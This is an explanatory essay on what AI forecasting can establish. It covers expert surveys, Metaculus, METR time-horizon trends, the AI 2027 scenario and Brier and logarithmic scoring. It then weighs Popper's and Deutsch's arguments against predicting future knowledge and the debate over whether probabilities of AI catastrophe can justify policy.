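# What forecasting the future of AI can and cannot establish

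## What an AI forecast claims and how it is scored

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate when artificial intelligence systems will reach given capabilities and what will follow. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) traces it to the field's founding conference at Dartmouth College in the 1950s, where attendees gave opinions on future progress. Forecasting now has its own research institutes, websites and mathematical models. Forecasters ask most often about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Definitions of AGI differ a good deal, so a forecast date means little without the definition it uses.

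In this report, a forecast is a claim about a future event or quantity, with a date or period and usually a probability.

### Five kinds of forecast

The oldest method is the expert survey. AI Impacts, a research nonprofit, has polled AI researchers since 2016 and published its fourth round in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, got 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The replies date from December 2024, so the opinions in the newest large survey were 21 months old when it came out. The sample probably also underrepresents researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues.

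The median year reported from a survey of AI timelines is the year at which a curve fitted to the responses reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a continuous distribution to each respondent's three points and then combine the distributions into one curve. They can do both steps in more than one way. The result also depends on how the question is asked. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some respondents were given a probability and asked for the year, while others were given a year and asked for the probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND review that language models largely drafted and its human authors checked. It reports that framing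 can shift the estimate by ten to fifteen years even under the same definition of AGI.

A forecasting platform is a website where members of the public enter probabilities and revise them as news arrives. The site combines these into a running community forecast. Writers on AGI cite Metaculus more than any other platform. Its forecasts are more up to date than a survey's, though its forecasters are self-selected.

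An expert panel sits between the two. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes one run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which computer scientists, economists and technologists answer monthly surveys about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. It published the panel's latest forecasts of when AGI will arrive in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

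Trend extrapolation projects a measured quantity forward from its past trend. The best-known example uses the time horizon tracked by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI agent is expected to complete at a stated success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a horizon of about a work week that doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, two more doublings would bring the horizon to a month of work some time in 2027.

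A long time horizon does not by itself give a date for AGI, because forecasters must also decide which horizon would count as AGI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), the forecasters who have relied on this measure most, say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they do not know which horizon corresponds to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one does.

Those three belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, which is the most widely read example of the remaining kind of forecast, the scenario. A scenario describes a course of events, with or without a probability. *AI 2027* describes itself as a best guess at how superhuman AI might arrive, and says it draws on trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, 2027 was at first Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion",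 the point at which AI research by AI systems becomes self-reinforcing. By publication his median had slipped to 2028, but his mode, the single most likely year, was still 2027. The median can be later than the mode when a forecaster allows for a long tail of late dates.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecast dates earlier again in November 2026. The biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outside readers cannot check much of the evidence behind the change.

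| Forecast | When the forecasters judged | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey (Portfolio) | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| The same survey | December 2024 | Every occupation is automatable | 2098 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
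| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if it comes before 2100 |
| METR trend (*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*, 2026) | METR's original paper, 2025 | AI does month-long expert tasks | 2027–2031 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over all its human ones | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

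The dates range from 2027 to 2098. Two of them come from the same survey and are 56 years apart, the earlier for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and the later for full automation of occupations. If machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation they could not do. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the economic deployment that full automation also requires. That explanation does not fit the question, because AI Impacts tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large.

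AI forecasts differ partly because they predict different events. An AI that replaces AI researchers could exist years before one that outperforms nearly every lawyer, accountant and teacher. But people also disagree about when the same event will happen. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that different people are timing different things. He then puts the chance that the AI Futures Project's own milestone arrives in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while the group calls it likely.

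### The parts of a forecast

A complete forecast has five parts: an event, a date, a condition, a probability, and resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for judging whether the event has happened. The AI Futures Project's November forecast shows what each part does and how easy it is to leave one out.

The event is the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher". Lifland and colleagues define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human team without AI. The date is 2027, on the condition that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. The probability is "likely", which presumably means more than half. They do give a Figure for a stronger system that could automate all white-collar work, with a 35–65% chance that it arrives before 2028.

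The forecast is weakest in how it would be resolved. The definition depends on which of two options a company would prefer, and the company is unlikely to face either in pure form. An outsider could argue for a long time about whether the event had happened. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that a forecasting target commonly needs to be well specified and open to unambiguous evaluation to be useful, and this one does not meet that standard.

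Resolution criteria for an AGI forecast have to name a test, a threshold or a judge as well as a definition, because people given the same definition can disagree about whether it has already been met. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of this small sample thought such a system already existed and 3.9% thought nobody could ever build one. The Forecasting Research Institute uses its panelists as the judge, and its AGI question depends on whether most of them come to agree that AGI exists. This settles the question but makes it a forecast about the panel's opinion.

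Conditions deserve more attention than they usually get. If governments or companies do slow AI development, the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is neither right nor wrong, because it made no claim about that world. The panel's condition works differently. Its median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100, and 2050 is the median year *given* that it does. A single forecaster holding both answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at

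0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

and would reach even odds only at some later year, when the conditional probability had climbed to 62.5%. Quoting "2050" without the condition makes the panel sound more confident of an early arrival than it is.

### Credence, calibration and scores

The probability in a forecast like these is a credence, which is one person's degree of belief stated as a number between 0 and 1. It is not an observed frequency, because there is no record of many civilisations from which to calculate how often AGI is built by 2050.

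Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of past cases that they use to estimate how likely a new case is. Some AI questions have a decent one, such as whether AI systems will max out a newly released benchmark within two years. Sarma and colleagues observe that this often happens to leading benchmarks, so a forecaster can count the cases and adjust from there. They call AGI unprecedented and say historical analogies are of limited value for forecasting it. An AGI forecaster who chose the class of transformative technologies would start from a very different number than one who chose technologies that experts wrongly thought were near.

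Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 to fifty separate events and forty of them happen, she is well calibrated at 0.8. But forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days and forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated over the year, but the forecasts won't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

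Scoring rules also reward forecasters for telling the wet days from the dry ones. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

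The score squares the error so that forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 0.8. If she reports 0.8, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she reports 1, it is 0.20, and if she reports 0.5, it is 0.25. In general, someone with credence *q* who reports *p* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* = *q*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*.

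The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, with the sign reversed so that, like the Brier score, it is a penalty. Our forecast of 0.8 receives a penalty of 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it does not. The two rules differ sharply on rare events. Suppose one forecaster gave a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gave it 0.01%, and it happened. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 9.2. A forecaster who had given it zero would get a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic penalty. The choice of rule therefore matters a lot when comparing forecasters on small chances of very bad outcomes.

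A single score is weak evidence of skill. An event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five. In those cases, a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.64, which is worse than the 0.09 for a forecast of 0.3. Telling skill from luck takes a long run of resolved questions, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The arrival of AGI can't provide such a run because it will happen at most once. A median date is also a poor test, since a median of 2042 means a probability of 0.5 that AGI arrives by then, which scores 0.25 whether or not it does. Scoring a forecaster on AGI therefore requires her probabilities for several years.

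Forecasts about the near future can be scored sooner, as long as the outcome is clear. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model put the chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues now interpret METR's report as implying a factor of 1.7. If they are right, the model's Brier score on this question is above 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1. But the 1.7 is an estimate. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and part of that acceleration has causes other than AI.

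### Four claims a forecasting programme needs

Anyone who runs a forecasting programme and wants others to act on it is committed to four separate claims:

1. Its questions have answers, which people will be able to recognise when the time comes.
2. Present evidence bears on those answers.
3. Others can check whether its forecasters have any skill.
4. Decisions go better with the forecasts than without them.

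A programme can succeed at some of these and fail at the rest. A question about AI in 2100 may have a definite answer that nothing we know today helps us predict. A forecaster with an excellent record may be answering questions that no decision depends on. Sarma and colleagues remark that an official who learns that some event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance. People in the field think much of this work remains to be done. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked a small group of experts what forecasting research should work on, and the experts' highest priorities included validating forecasts that have not yet resolved and making forecasts useful for action.

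The main disagreements about AI forecasting are over which of the claims to accept. METR, the AI Futures Project and others who extrapolate measured trends argue that present evidence bears on the answers, because AI capabilities have followed fairly regular curves. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also relies on data but argues that records of real work inside OpenAI and Google indicate much slower progress than the benchmark curves do. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the superforecasters, argues that others can check forecasters' skill by scoring many predictions against what happened. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that anyone can do this for probabilities of AI catastrophe, and conclude that governments should not base policy on those probabilities. The philosopher Karl Popper called unconditional predictions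 of the course of history "prophecy". He denied that we could learn that course from present evidence, because it depends on knowledge nobody has yet.

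## The argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

Popper's argument is a more basic threat to AI forecasting than any objection to the data. If it is sound and applies to AI, present evidence does not bear on the questions people most want answered, so better surveys or curve-fitting will not help.

Popper aimed this argument at what he called historicism, the view that the social sciences exist mainly to predict history, and can do so by finding its underlying laws or trends. He had briefly been a Marxist in his teens, and Marxism was the form of historicism he knew best. In articles published in 1944 and 1945, he argued that historicism was a poor method. By 1957, when the articles became a book, *The Poverty of Historicism*, he believed he could refute it by logic alone, and he outlined the refutation in the preface.

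### Popper's five steps

Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, quotes the outline in full. His own target is longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a top moral priority. Shortened, Popper's steps are these:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
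3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history that would do for society what theoretical physics does for nature.
5. So historicism has a misconceived aim, and it collapses.

Popper called the second step decisive. He had a proof of it, but he also thought it convincing without one, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow".

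He then limited the argument in a way that people who cite it often leave out. It rules out predicting historical developments only "to the extent" that the growth of knowledge may influence them. Economists can still test a theory by predicting that certain developments will take place under certain conditions.

Step 3 needs that qualification because new knowledge can strongly influence history and still leave many features of it unchanged. Demographers can say roughly how many thirty-year-olds France will have in 2040, because most of those people are already alive. Steps 1 and 2 therefore support a narrower conclusion than Popper's, that nobody can predict the features of history that depend on future discoveries. This conclusion may still apply to forecasts of AGI, since its arrival may well depend on such discoveries.

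### Prophecy, laws and trends

Popper separated conditional predictions, which have the form "if X happens, Y will happen", from prophecies, which have the form "Y will happen". He thought that natural science mostly produces the conditional kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Astronomers can predict eclipses without an "if" because they combine a conditional prediction with observations. They use the laws of motion and gravitation to calculate where the moon will be if the bodies of the solar system start from certain positions and nothing disturbs them. They then observe that the bodies are in those positions and that nothing large is approaching.

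Popper argued that long-term prediction works only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". The solar system fits this description because vast empty space separates it from other systems and its motions repeat, but modern society does not, because it changes quickly and does not return to earlier states.

AI forecasters have no law that gives the date of AGI from the current state of the field, and nobody can check that nothing will disturb the field over the next twenty years. Forecasters use trends instead, and Popper warned against confusing trends with laws. A law holds everywhere and always, whereas a trend describes one stretch of history and lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it. Popper did not deny that trends exist or that noticing them is useful, but he objected that historicists cannot imagine the conditions under which their favourite trends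 would stop.

This complaint is fair against anyone who treats a trend as certain to continue. It has less force against a forecaster who attaches a condition and a probability, as the AI Futures Project does for 2027. A probability below 1 already allows for the trend to fail, and how often such trends fail is an empirical question. *An Apologia for Theoretical History* (1997), a critique of Popper from within the philosophy of history, proposes that researchers look for middle-range laws and for the boundaries within which a trend operates. For AI, that would mean identifying which supplies of chips, money and researchers sustain a trend, and what would happen to it if one of them ran short.

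Popper also recognised what he called technological prediction, which tells people what they can do to bring about or avoid a result. Forecasts of AGI are hard to classify as either technological prediction or prophecy. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* puts speculation about the Singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, in a border zone between the two. The Singularity is a matter of engineering because people would have to build the machines, but as described by those who predict it, it would also reveal permanent limits on what human beings can understand.

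### The proof that no predictor can predict its own results

Popper gave the proof of step 2 in *The Open Universe*, which he had largely written by 1962 and published in 1982. Masrani notes that Popper credited the technique to a personal communication from Alan Turing in about 1950.

Suppose a calculating machine never makes an error and has all the laws of nature and a complete description of itself and its surroundings at midnight. Someone asks it to predict everything it will have worked out by noon. That includes its work on this question, so the prediction has to describe the calculation that produces it, as well as the process of writing that description. Each piece of writing takes time and adds something more to describe. The machine can complete the account only when the work is over, and by then the account is a report of the past. A faster machine has the same problem, because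 it also has more of its own work to describe.

Popper then treated a society of scientists and machines that pass results to one another as a single predictor. If no predictor can predict its own future results, no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

A shorter argument in the spirit of Turing's work on computation replaces the delay with a contradiction. Suppose a program F could always predict whether any other program will answer yes or no. A programmer could then write a program G that asks F what G will answer, and gives the opposite answer:

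- If F predicts that G will answer yes, G answers no.
- If F predicts that G will answer no, G answers yes.

F is wrong about G either way, so no program can be an F that is always right and that other programs can consult.

Both arguments use an extremely high standard for prediction. Under the first, a prediction must be complete, and under the second, it must never fail. Popper used this standard because he was arguing in *The Open Universe* against Laplace, who imagined an intelligence that could calculate the whole future from the present state of every particle. The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books in 1983, accepted as reasonable Popper's point that no calculator can predict its own future "with certainty". Forecasters who estimate the probability of one event by one date are attempting something far more modest than what Laplace imagined.

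### From the wheel to *AI 2027*

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre similarly argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that nobody can predict a radically new concept, because stating the prediction requires already having the concept. In his example, two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first struggles to describe a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, then realizes that nobody is going to invent the wheel because he has just invented it by describing it.

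David Deutsch, a physicist who follows Popper on the theory of knowledge, extended the argument to probabilities in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). A roulette player does not know which number will come up, but she knows what the numbers are and how likely each one is. Nobody can list the possible discoveries in advance, so Deutsch concludes that probabilities cannot be assigned to them. He points out that people in 1900 had not thought of nuclear power or the internet at all, so they had not judged them unlikely.

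Followers of Deutsch have applied this argument to *AI 2027*. Brett Hall, whose podcast explains Deutsch's ideas, made a long series of videos about it. These critics object that the scenario extrapolates the creation of knowledge from present trends, although nobody can derive tomorrow's explanations from today's, and that a prophecy in statistical form is still a prophecy. They also reject the defence that the scenario may be wrong only about the timing, because that defence assumes the event is coming. The objection applies more strongly to a scenario than to a date alone, because a scenario has to describe what happens on the way to superhuman AI, and much of that is research.

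Popper's admirers disagree about how far his argument goes. Hall holds that every prediction involving people is a prophecy. Masrani thinks this is a misreading, and in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?* he gives the counterexample that his landlord will be upset if he stops paying the rent. If every prediction about people had to be wrong, he could predict the opposite and be right, but that prediction would also have to be wrong. This contradiction refutes the claim that all predictions about people are false. Hall could still claim that none of them is justified. The landlord example counts against that claim only if we add, as most of us would, that Masrani has excellent grounds for his prediction.

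Masrani instead distinguishes conditional predictions from claims about the course of history, which Popper's proof rules out. His examples come from Javier Milei, the economist who became Argentina's president in 2023. Milei had forecast what inflation would do if the government lifted its currency controls under certain conditions. Masrani accepts this as a prediction, because people can check whether the conditions held and what followed. Milei had also written of a coming technological singularity without giving a date, and Masrani classes that as a claim about the course of history.

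Several AI forecasts seem to pass that test. The AI Futures Project, for example, gives a date and a condition. But Masrani's earlier essay called "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" completely nonsensical even though it includes a date, so he must require more than that. His deeper objection is that no law supports the AGI claim, and that objection would also count against many economic forecasts.

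### A bet on an open problem

All of these arguments are strongest against forecasts of what a discovery will be. They are much weaker against forecasts that a discovery will happen, when it will happen, or what it will lead to. For example, someone can bet that mathematicians will solve a certain open problem by a certain year without knowing the solution.

Take an imaginary list of a hundred open problems of similar difficulty, and suppose that mathematicians have been solving about 3% of the remaining ones each year. If nothing else distinguishes a problem on the list, and the rate holds, the chance that someone solves it within ten years is

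1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

Someone who offers odds on that basis does not know any of the proof and may not know what kind of mathematics it will use. She can still state the bet exactly, because mathematicians wrote down the question long before anyone could answer it, and they have a good procedure for deciding whether a proof is correct.

Masrani seems to accept this distinction. In the forum debate that led to his essay, a commenter objected that he could predict now, with even odds, that in a minute he would know that a coin had landed heads. Masrani answered that this predicted only that he would have some knowledge, not its content. Similarly, he said, predicting that physicists will one day unify quantum mechanics and general relativity is different from describing the theory that does it. Many AI forecasts are of the type he allows, because they predict that some system will be able to do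 a job but leave open how it will work.

The Stone Age forecaster in MacIntyre's story could instead have predicted that within ten years somebody would find an easier way to move heavy stones than dragging them. His friend would have understood the prediction, and they could have agreed on how to check it, without either of them inventing anything. This prediction describes the discovery by what it would do, which is also how people define AGI. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions a real case in which some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make a set.

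This way of describing a discovery also lets people forecast some of its effects. Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is true. They therefore know some of what would follow from a proof, but not what else the methods in that proof would make possible, which might matter more. Similarly, if an AI system could replace every researcher in a company, it follows more or less from the description that the company could do without them. But no one can infer from the description what the system would go on to discover. For this reason, forecasts of a world long after AGI are much less reliable than forecasts of AGI.

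The date is the weak part of an AGI forecast. The 26% was based on the rate at which people had solved a recorded set of similar problems. There is no such record for AGI, so a forecaster can state the question as clearly as the mathematician does and still have very little idea of the rate.

### Outside observers and uncertain forecasts

Popper's proof is about a predictor forecasting its own results, but most AI forecasters are trying to predict other people's results. The academics who answer surveys and the forecasters on Metaculus are mostly not the people who will build AGI, if anyone does.

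G, the contrary program, can prove F wrong only because it has access to F's prediction. If the prediction is hidden from G, the contradiction disappears. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, argues that such puzzles show nothing about whether deterministic systems are predictable, and that they reduce to the obvious fact that nobody can make a prediction while also acting to disprove it.

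But in a sense, nobody who studies human history is an outsider. The philosophers Rummens and Cuypers distinguish a predictor that is part of the universe it predicts from one that stands outside it, and everyone who forecasts AI is of the first sort. Forecasters live in the same society as the researchers and read the same papers, and companies read their forecasts, which can change what happens. Popper's claim about societies therefore covers them. It rules out a society working out all of its future knowledge in advance. Rummens and Cuypers define their embedded predictor in similarly sweeping terms, as one able to predict *all* future events.

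A forecaster usually wants to know one fact about one part of society, and may be able to predict it without predicting future knowledge. A novelist cannot say today what sentences she will write next year, because if she could, she would already have written them, but she may well be able to say that she'll finish the book by June. Her publisher can probably predict the finishing date better than she can, without knowing any more about the sentences, because he has worked with dozens of novelists and remembers when they said they would finish.

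The proofs also leave room for uncertain forecasts. They show that no predictor can be complete and infallible about its own future, but forecasters who say 70% could still be right 70% of the time. In the second proof, F fails on G but might still be right about almost every program not written to defeat it. McDonough restates Popper's basic idea as the claim that unforeseeable advances in knowledge *might* thwart any prediction about human development. A forecaster can accept this claim and treat it as one reason to say 70% instead of 100%.

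Deutsch's objection is harder to answer because it is aimed directly at probabilities. A forecaster can give probabilities without listing all the ways the next thirty years of research might go, which Deutsch is right to say nobody can do. "AGI arrives by 2050" and "AGI does not arrive by 2050" together cover every possibility, including those nobody has imagined, provided that AGI is defined clearly enough to tell which statement is true. She can give the first a probability of 0.4 and the second 0.6 without contradicting herself. Similarly, somebody in 1900 who could not have given odds on nuclear power could still have given odds that a source of energy unknown to him would be lighting cities within a century.

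The roulette player can justify her odds by counting the wheel's equal pockets. Nobody can count possible discoveries this way, so the forecaster's 0.4 still needs some other justification, such as the record of similar cases or the forecaster's own record. Deutsch has ruled out one way of justifying a probability, but he would need a further argument to show that no other way exists.

In his example from 1900, the man who gave odds on an unknown source of energy would still not have thought to ask about reactor accidents or nuclear waste. Assigning probabilities does not solve this problem, because forecasters can answer only the questions somebody has thought to ask, and a radically new idea raises new ones. An excellent score on this year's AI questions is therefore little evidence that they include the ones that will turn out to matter.

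### Is future knowledge unpredictable only by definition?

Some of the argument's appeal may come from a play on words. Samuel Brittan, recommending Popper's book in 2005, wrote that it puts an end to all futurology because the future depends on new knowledge "which by definition we do not have today". According to a Mises Wire article, the words "by definition" are where Popper goes wrong. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, then we have none of it now, but that doesn't tell us how much of it there will be. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the right answers to questions he can't answer correctly. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions.

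The article accepts that unforeseen discoveries will very likely shape history and denies only that Popper has proved it by logic. I think that is correct, but it weakens his case less than it might seem to, because everyone in the debate expects many surprises. The objection defeats his claim to have refuted historicism for "strictly logical reasons" but leaves him a strong argument from experience.

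Another problem with the definition is that it excludes from "future knowledge" anything that somebody predicts correctly, because she knew it already. Physicists described the Higgs boson in 1964, and experimenters confirmed its existence in 2012. Between those dates it was a conjecture, and many physicists expected it to become established knowledge. They were right about what would be discovered and that it would be discovered. A defender of Popper can reply that the creative step had already happened by 1964 and that no one had predicted that step. This is plausible, but anyone who makes this reply concedes that forecasters can foresee some of what science will come to accept, including some of the most important parts, once the idea is in circulation.

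Philosophers have argued over the proof for decades. Peter Urbach asked in the title of a 1978 paper whether any of Popper's arguments against historicism was valid. Alexander Rosenberg wrote about scientific innovation and the limits of social prediction in 1993. He shares the logical positivists' conviction that prediction is essential to the growth of scientific knowledge. On that view, if innovation makes society unpredictable, it also puts the social sciences in doubt. Lagerspetz (2004), in *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, reconstructs Popper's argument and defends it against some of its critics, but maintains that the argument itself rests on a weak form of historicism.

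Popper's first step, that the growth of knowledge shapes history, has to hold for the future as well as the past. If knowledge stopped growing, or stopped mattering, his argument would no longer work. We expect knowledge to keep shaping history because it has done so until now, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites this empirical evidence. I think this extrapolation from a trend is very safe, but anyone who accepts it has already agreed that at least one large-scale claim about the future deserves belief.

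Even readers with some sympathy for Popper tend to narrow his conclusion. McDonough thinks the argument refutes only certain versions of "scientific" historicism. In *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, Sandberg (2021) set out to identify where the critique goes too far and which long-range claims about the future could still be studied in a falsifiable way.

### Whether AI differs from climate in kind or in degree

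Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected to Masrani that if Popper's argument excluded every forecast that depends on future technology, it would seem to exclude a lot of climate policy. How much harm a warmer climate does in 2100 depends partly on future batteries, carbon capture, fusion and international politics. These are clear examples of what Popper said nobody could predict, yet hardly anyone concludes that governments should stop planning. Daniel accepted that AI is harder to forecast than climate but held that the two "differ in degree but not in kind". Forecasters can make conditional statements about both. For AI, he suggested, they could estimate what computing power equivalent to a human brain would cost by a given year if the price of computing kept falling at its past rate.

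Masrani replied that AI forecasts differ in kind from climate forecasts because they use only trends, while climate forecasts use laws. Carbon dioxide traps heat and will still do so in 2100. The Clausius–Clapeyron relation, known since the nineteenth century, gives the amount of extra water vapour that warmer air can hold, and this vapour adds to the warming because it also traps heat. Masrani argued that trends stop, and that no comparable law guarantees that AI will keep improving.

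I think Masrani and Daniel are each right about a different part of a climate forecast. The warming that follows from a given amount of carbon dioxide depends mostly on physics, and Masrani is right that AI forecasting has no equivalent. AI researchers describe "scaling laws", which relate a model's errors in predicting text to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. But these are patterns found in experiments, and they don't show which abilities a model will have at a given level of error. The amount of carbon dioxide that people will emit over eighty years, however, depends on inventions and elections, and Daniel is right that the climate forecaster is guessing about these much as the AI forecaster does.

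Masrani's own evidence narrows the gap further. He cites a 2008 survey, reported by the statistician Nate Silver, in which only 19% of climate scientists thought their models did a good job of projecting sea levels fifty years ahead. Masrani takes this to show that only modest climate predictions, close to the physics, deserve confidence. But a planner who builds a sea wall for 2060 relies on forecasts that fall well short of his standard, and she may still be wise to build it.

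### Dates that depend on ideas nobody has had

Only the part of Popper's argument about dates survives these tests. If AGI requires ideas that nobody has had yet, and nobody knows how many, present evidence is a rather weak guide to when it will arrive.

A toy calculation shows how little. Suppose that AGI needs a number of new ideas, *N*, and that researchers have to find them one after another. Each idea turns up at random, after an average wait of five years. The chance of having them all within ten years depends enormously on *N*:

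| New ideas needed | Average wait | Chance of having them all within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 86% |
| 2 | 10 years | 59% |
| 4 | 20 years | 14% |
| 10 | 50 years | 0.005% |

A forecaster who thinks that one, four and ten ideas are equally likely gets an overall chance of about 34%. If she shifts her credences to 60%, 30% and 10% without learning anything new about AI, the chance rises to about 56%. The five years is also a guess, and it may change because AI systems might help to find the ideas. If research went twice as fast, the 14% in the third row would become 57%.

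The toy model leaves out the possibility that *N* is zero. Existing methods may lead to AGI once engineers refine them and supply enough chips and data. The date would then depend on investment and engineering, so Popper's argument would have little bearing on it, and forecasters could reasonably use measured trends. The followers of Deutsch who attacked *AI 2027* think instead that AGI needs a breakthrough in understanding how people create explanations, and that nobody is close to one.

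Neither side can determine *N* from a chart. A curve would rise steadily if no new ideas were missing, but it could also do so if an essential idea were missing and the curve measured something that did not depend on it. Steady progress on longer and longer tasks is some evidence that *N* is small, and each year of it strengthens the case a little. How much depends on whether the tasks require abilities that current systems might lack.

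## The objection that probabilities of AI catastrophe lack justification

Popper's argument does not rule out giving probabilities for events that depend on future discoveries, but it does not establish what would justify one probability over another. Justification matters most for catastrophes, because people cite these probabilities when they ask governments to restrict AI. Many in the field call their own estimate a p(doom), the probability that AI will kill everyone or leave humanity permanently ruined or powerless. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that nobody has justified any p(doom) well enough for a government to act on it. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, is on their website, AI as Normal Technology.

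### Justifying a policy to the people who bear its cost

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who act on a probability therefore have to explain it to the public, and they can do that only if the forecaster has explained it to them. Someone who publishes odds on a horse race doesn't have to justify them, because everyone is free to ignore them. But if a government bans companies from releasing AI models openly, for anyone to download and modify, the people who would have used those models lose them because of a risk that may never materialise, and they can fairly ask how the forecaster arrived at the probability.

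The objection is narrower than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting AI catastrophe as research, and they accept that the forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. They also think forecasts of nearer milestones, such as effects on jobs, have a place in policy. They do not deny that a one-off event can have a probability, and they largely agree on this with the blogger Scott Alexander, who defends such probabilities in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*.

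Alexander first argues that percentages let people express differences that words blur. People are "very unlikely" to reach either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, but reaching Andromeda would require overturning known physics. He also denies that a probability should indicate how much its author knows. He considers a fair coin, a coin biased toward an unknown side, and an unknown device whose two outcomes someone has randomly labelled heads and tails. Heads should be given a 50% probability in each case, although we know far more about the fair coin than about the device. He says that people can ask if they want to know how much knowledge lies behind a number.

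For a single bet, he is right. But the cases come apart once somebody can gather evidence before betting. Suppose the biased coin lands on its favoured side 90% of the time, and a first toss comes up heads. The chance of heads on the next toss is now

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

while for the fair coin it is still 0.5. An official who has to choose between acting now and paying for research needs to know which kind of 50% she is looking at.

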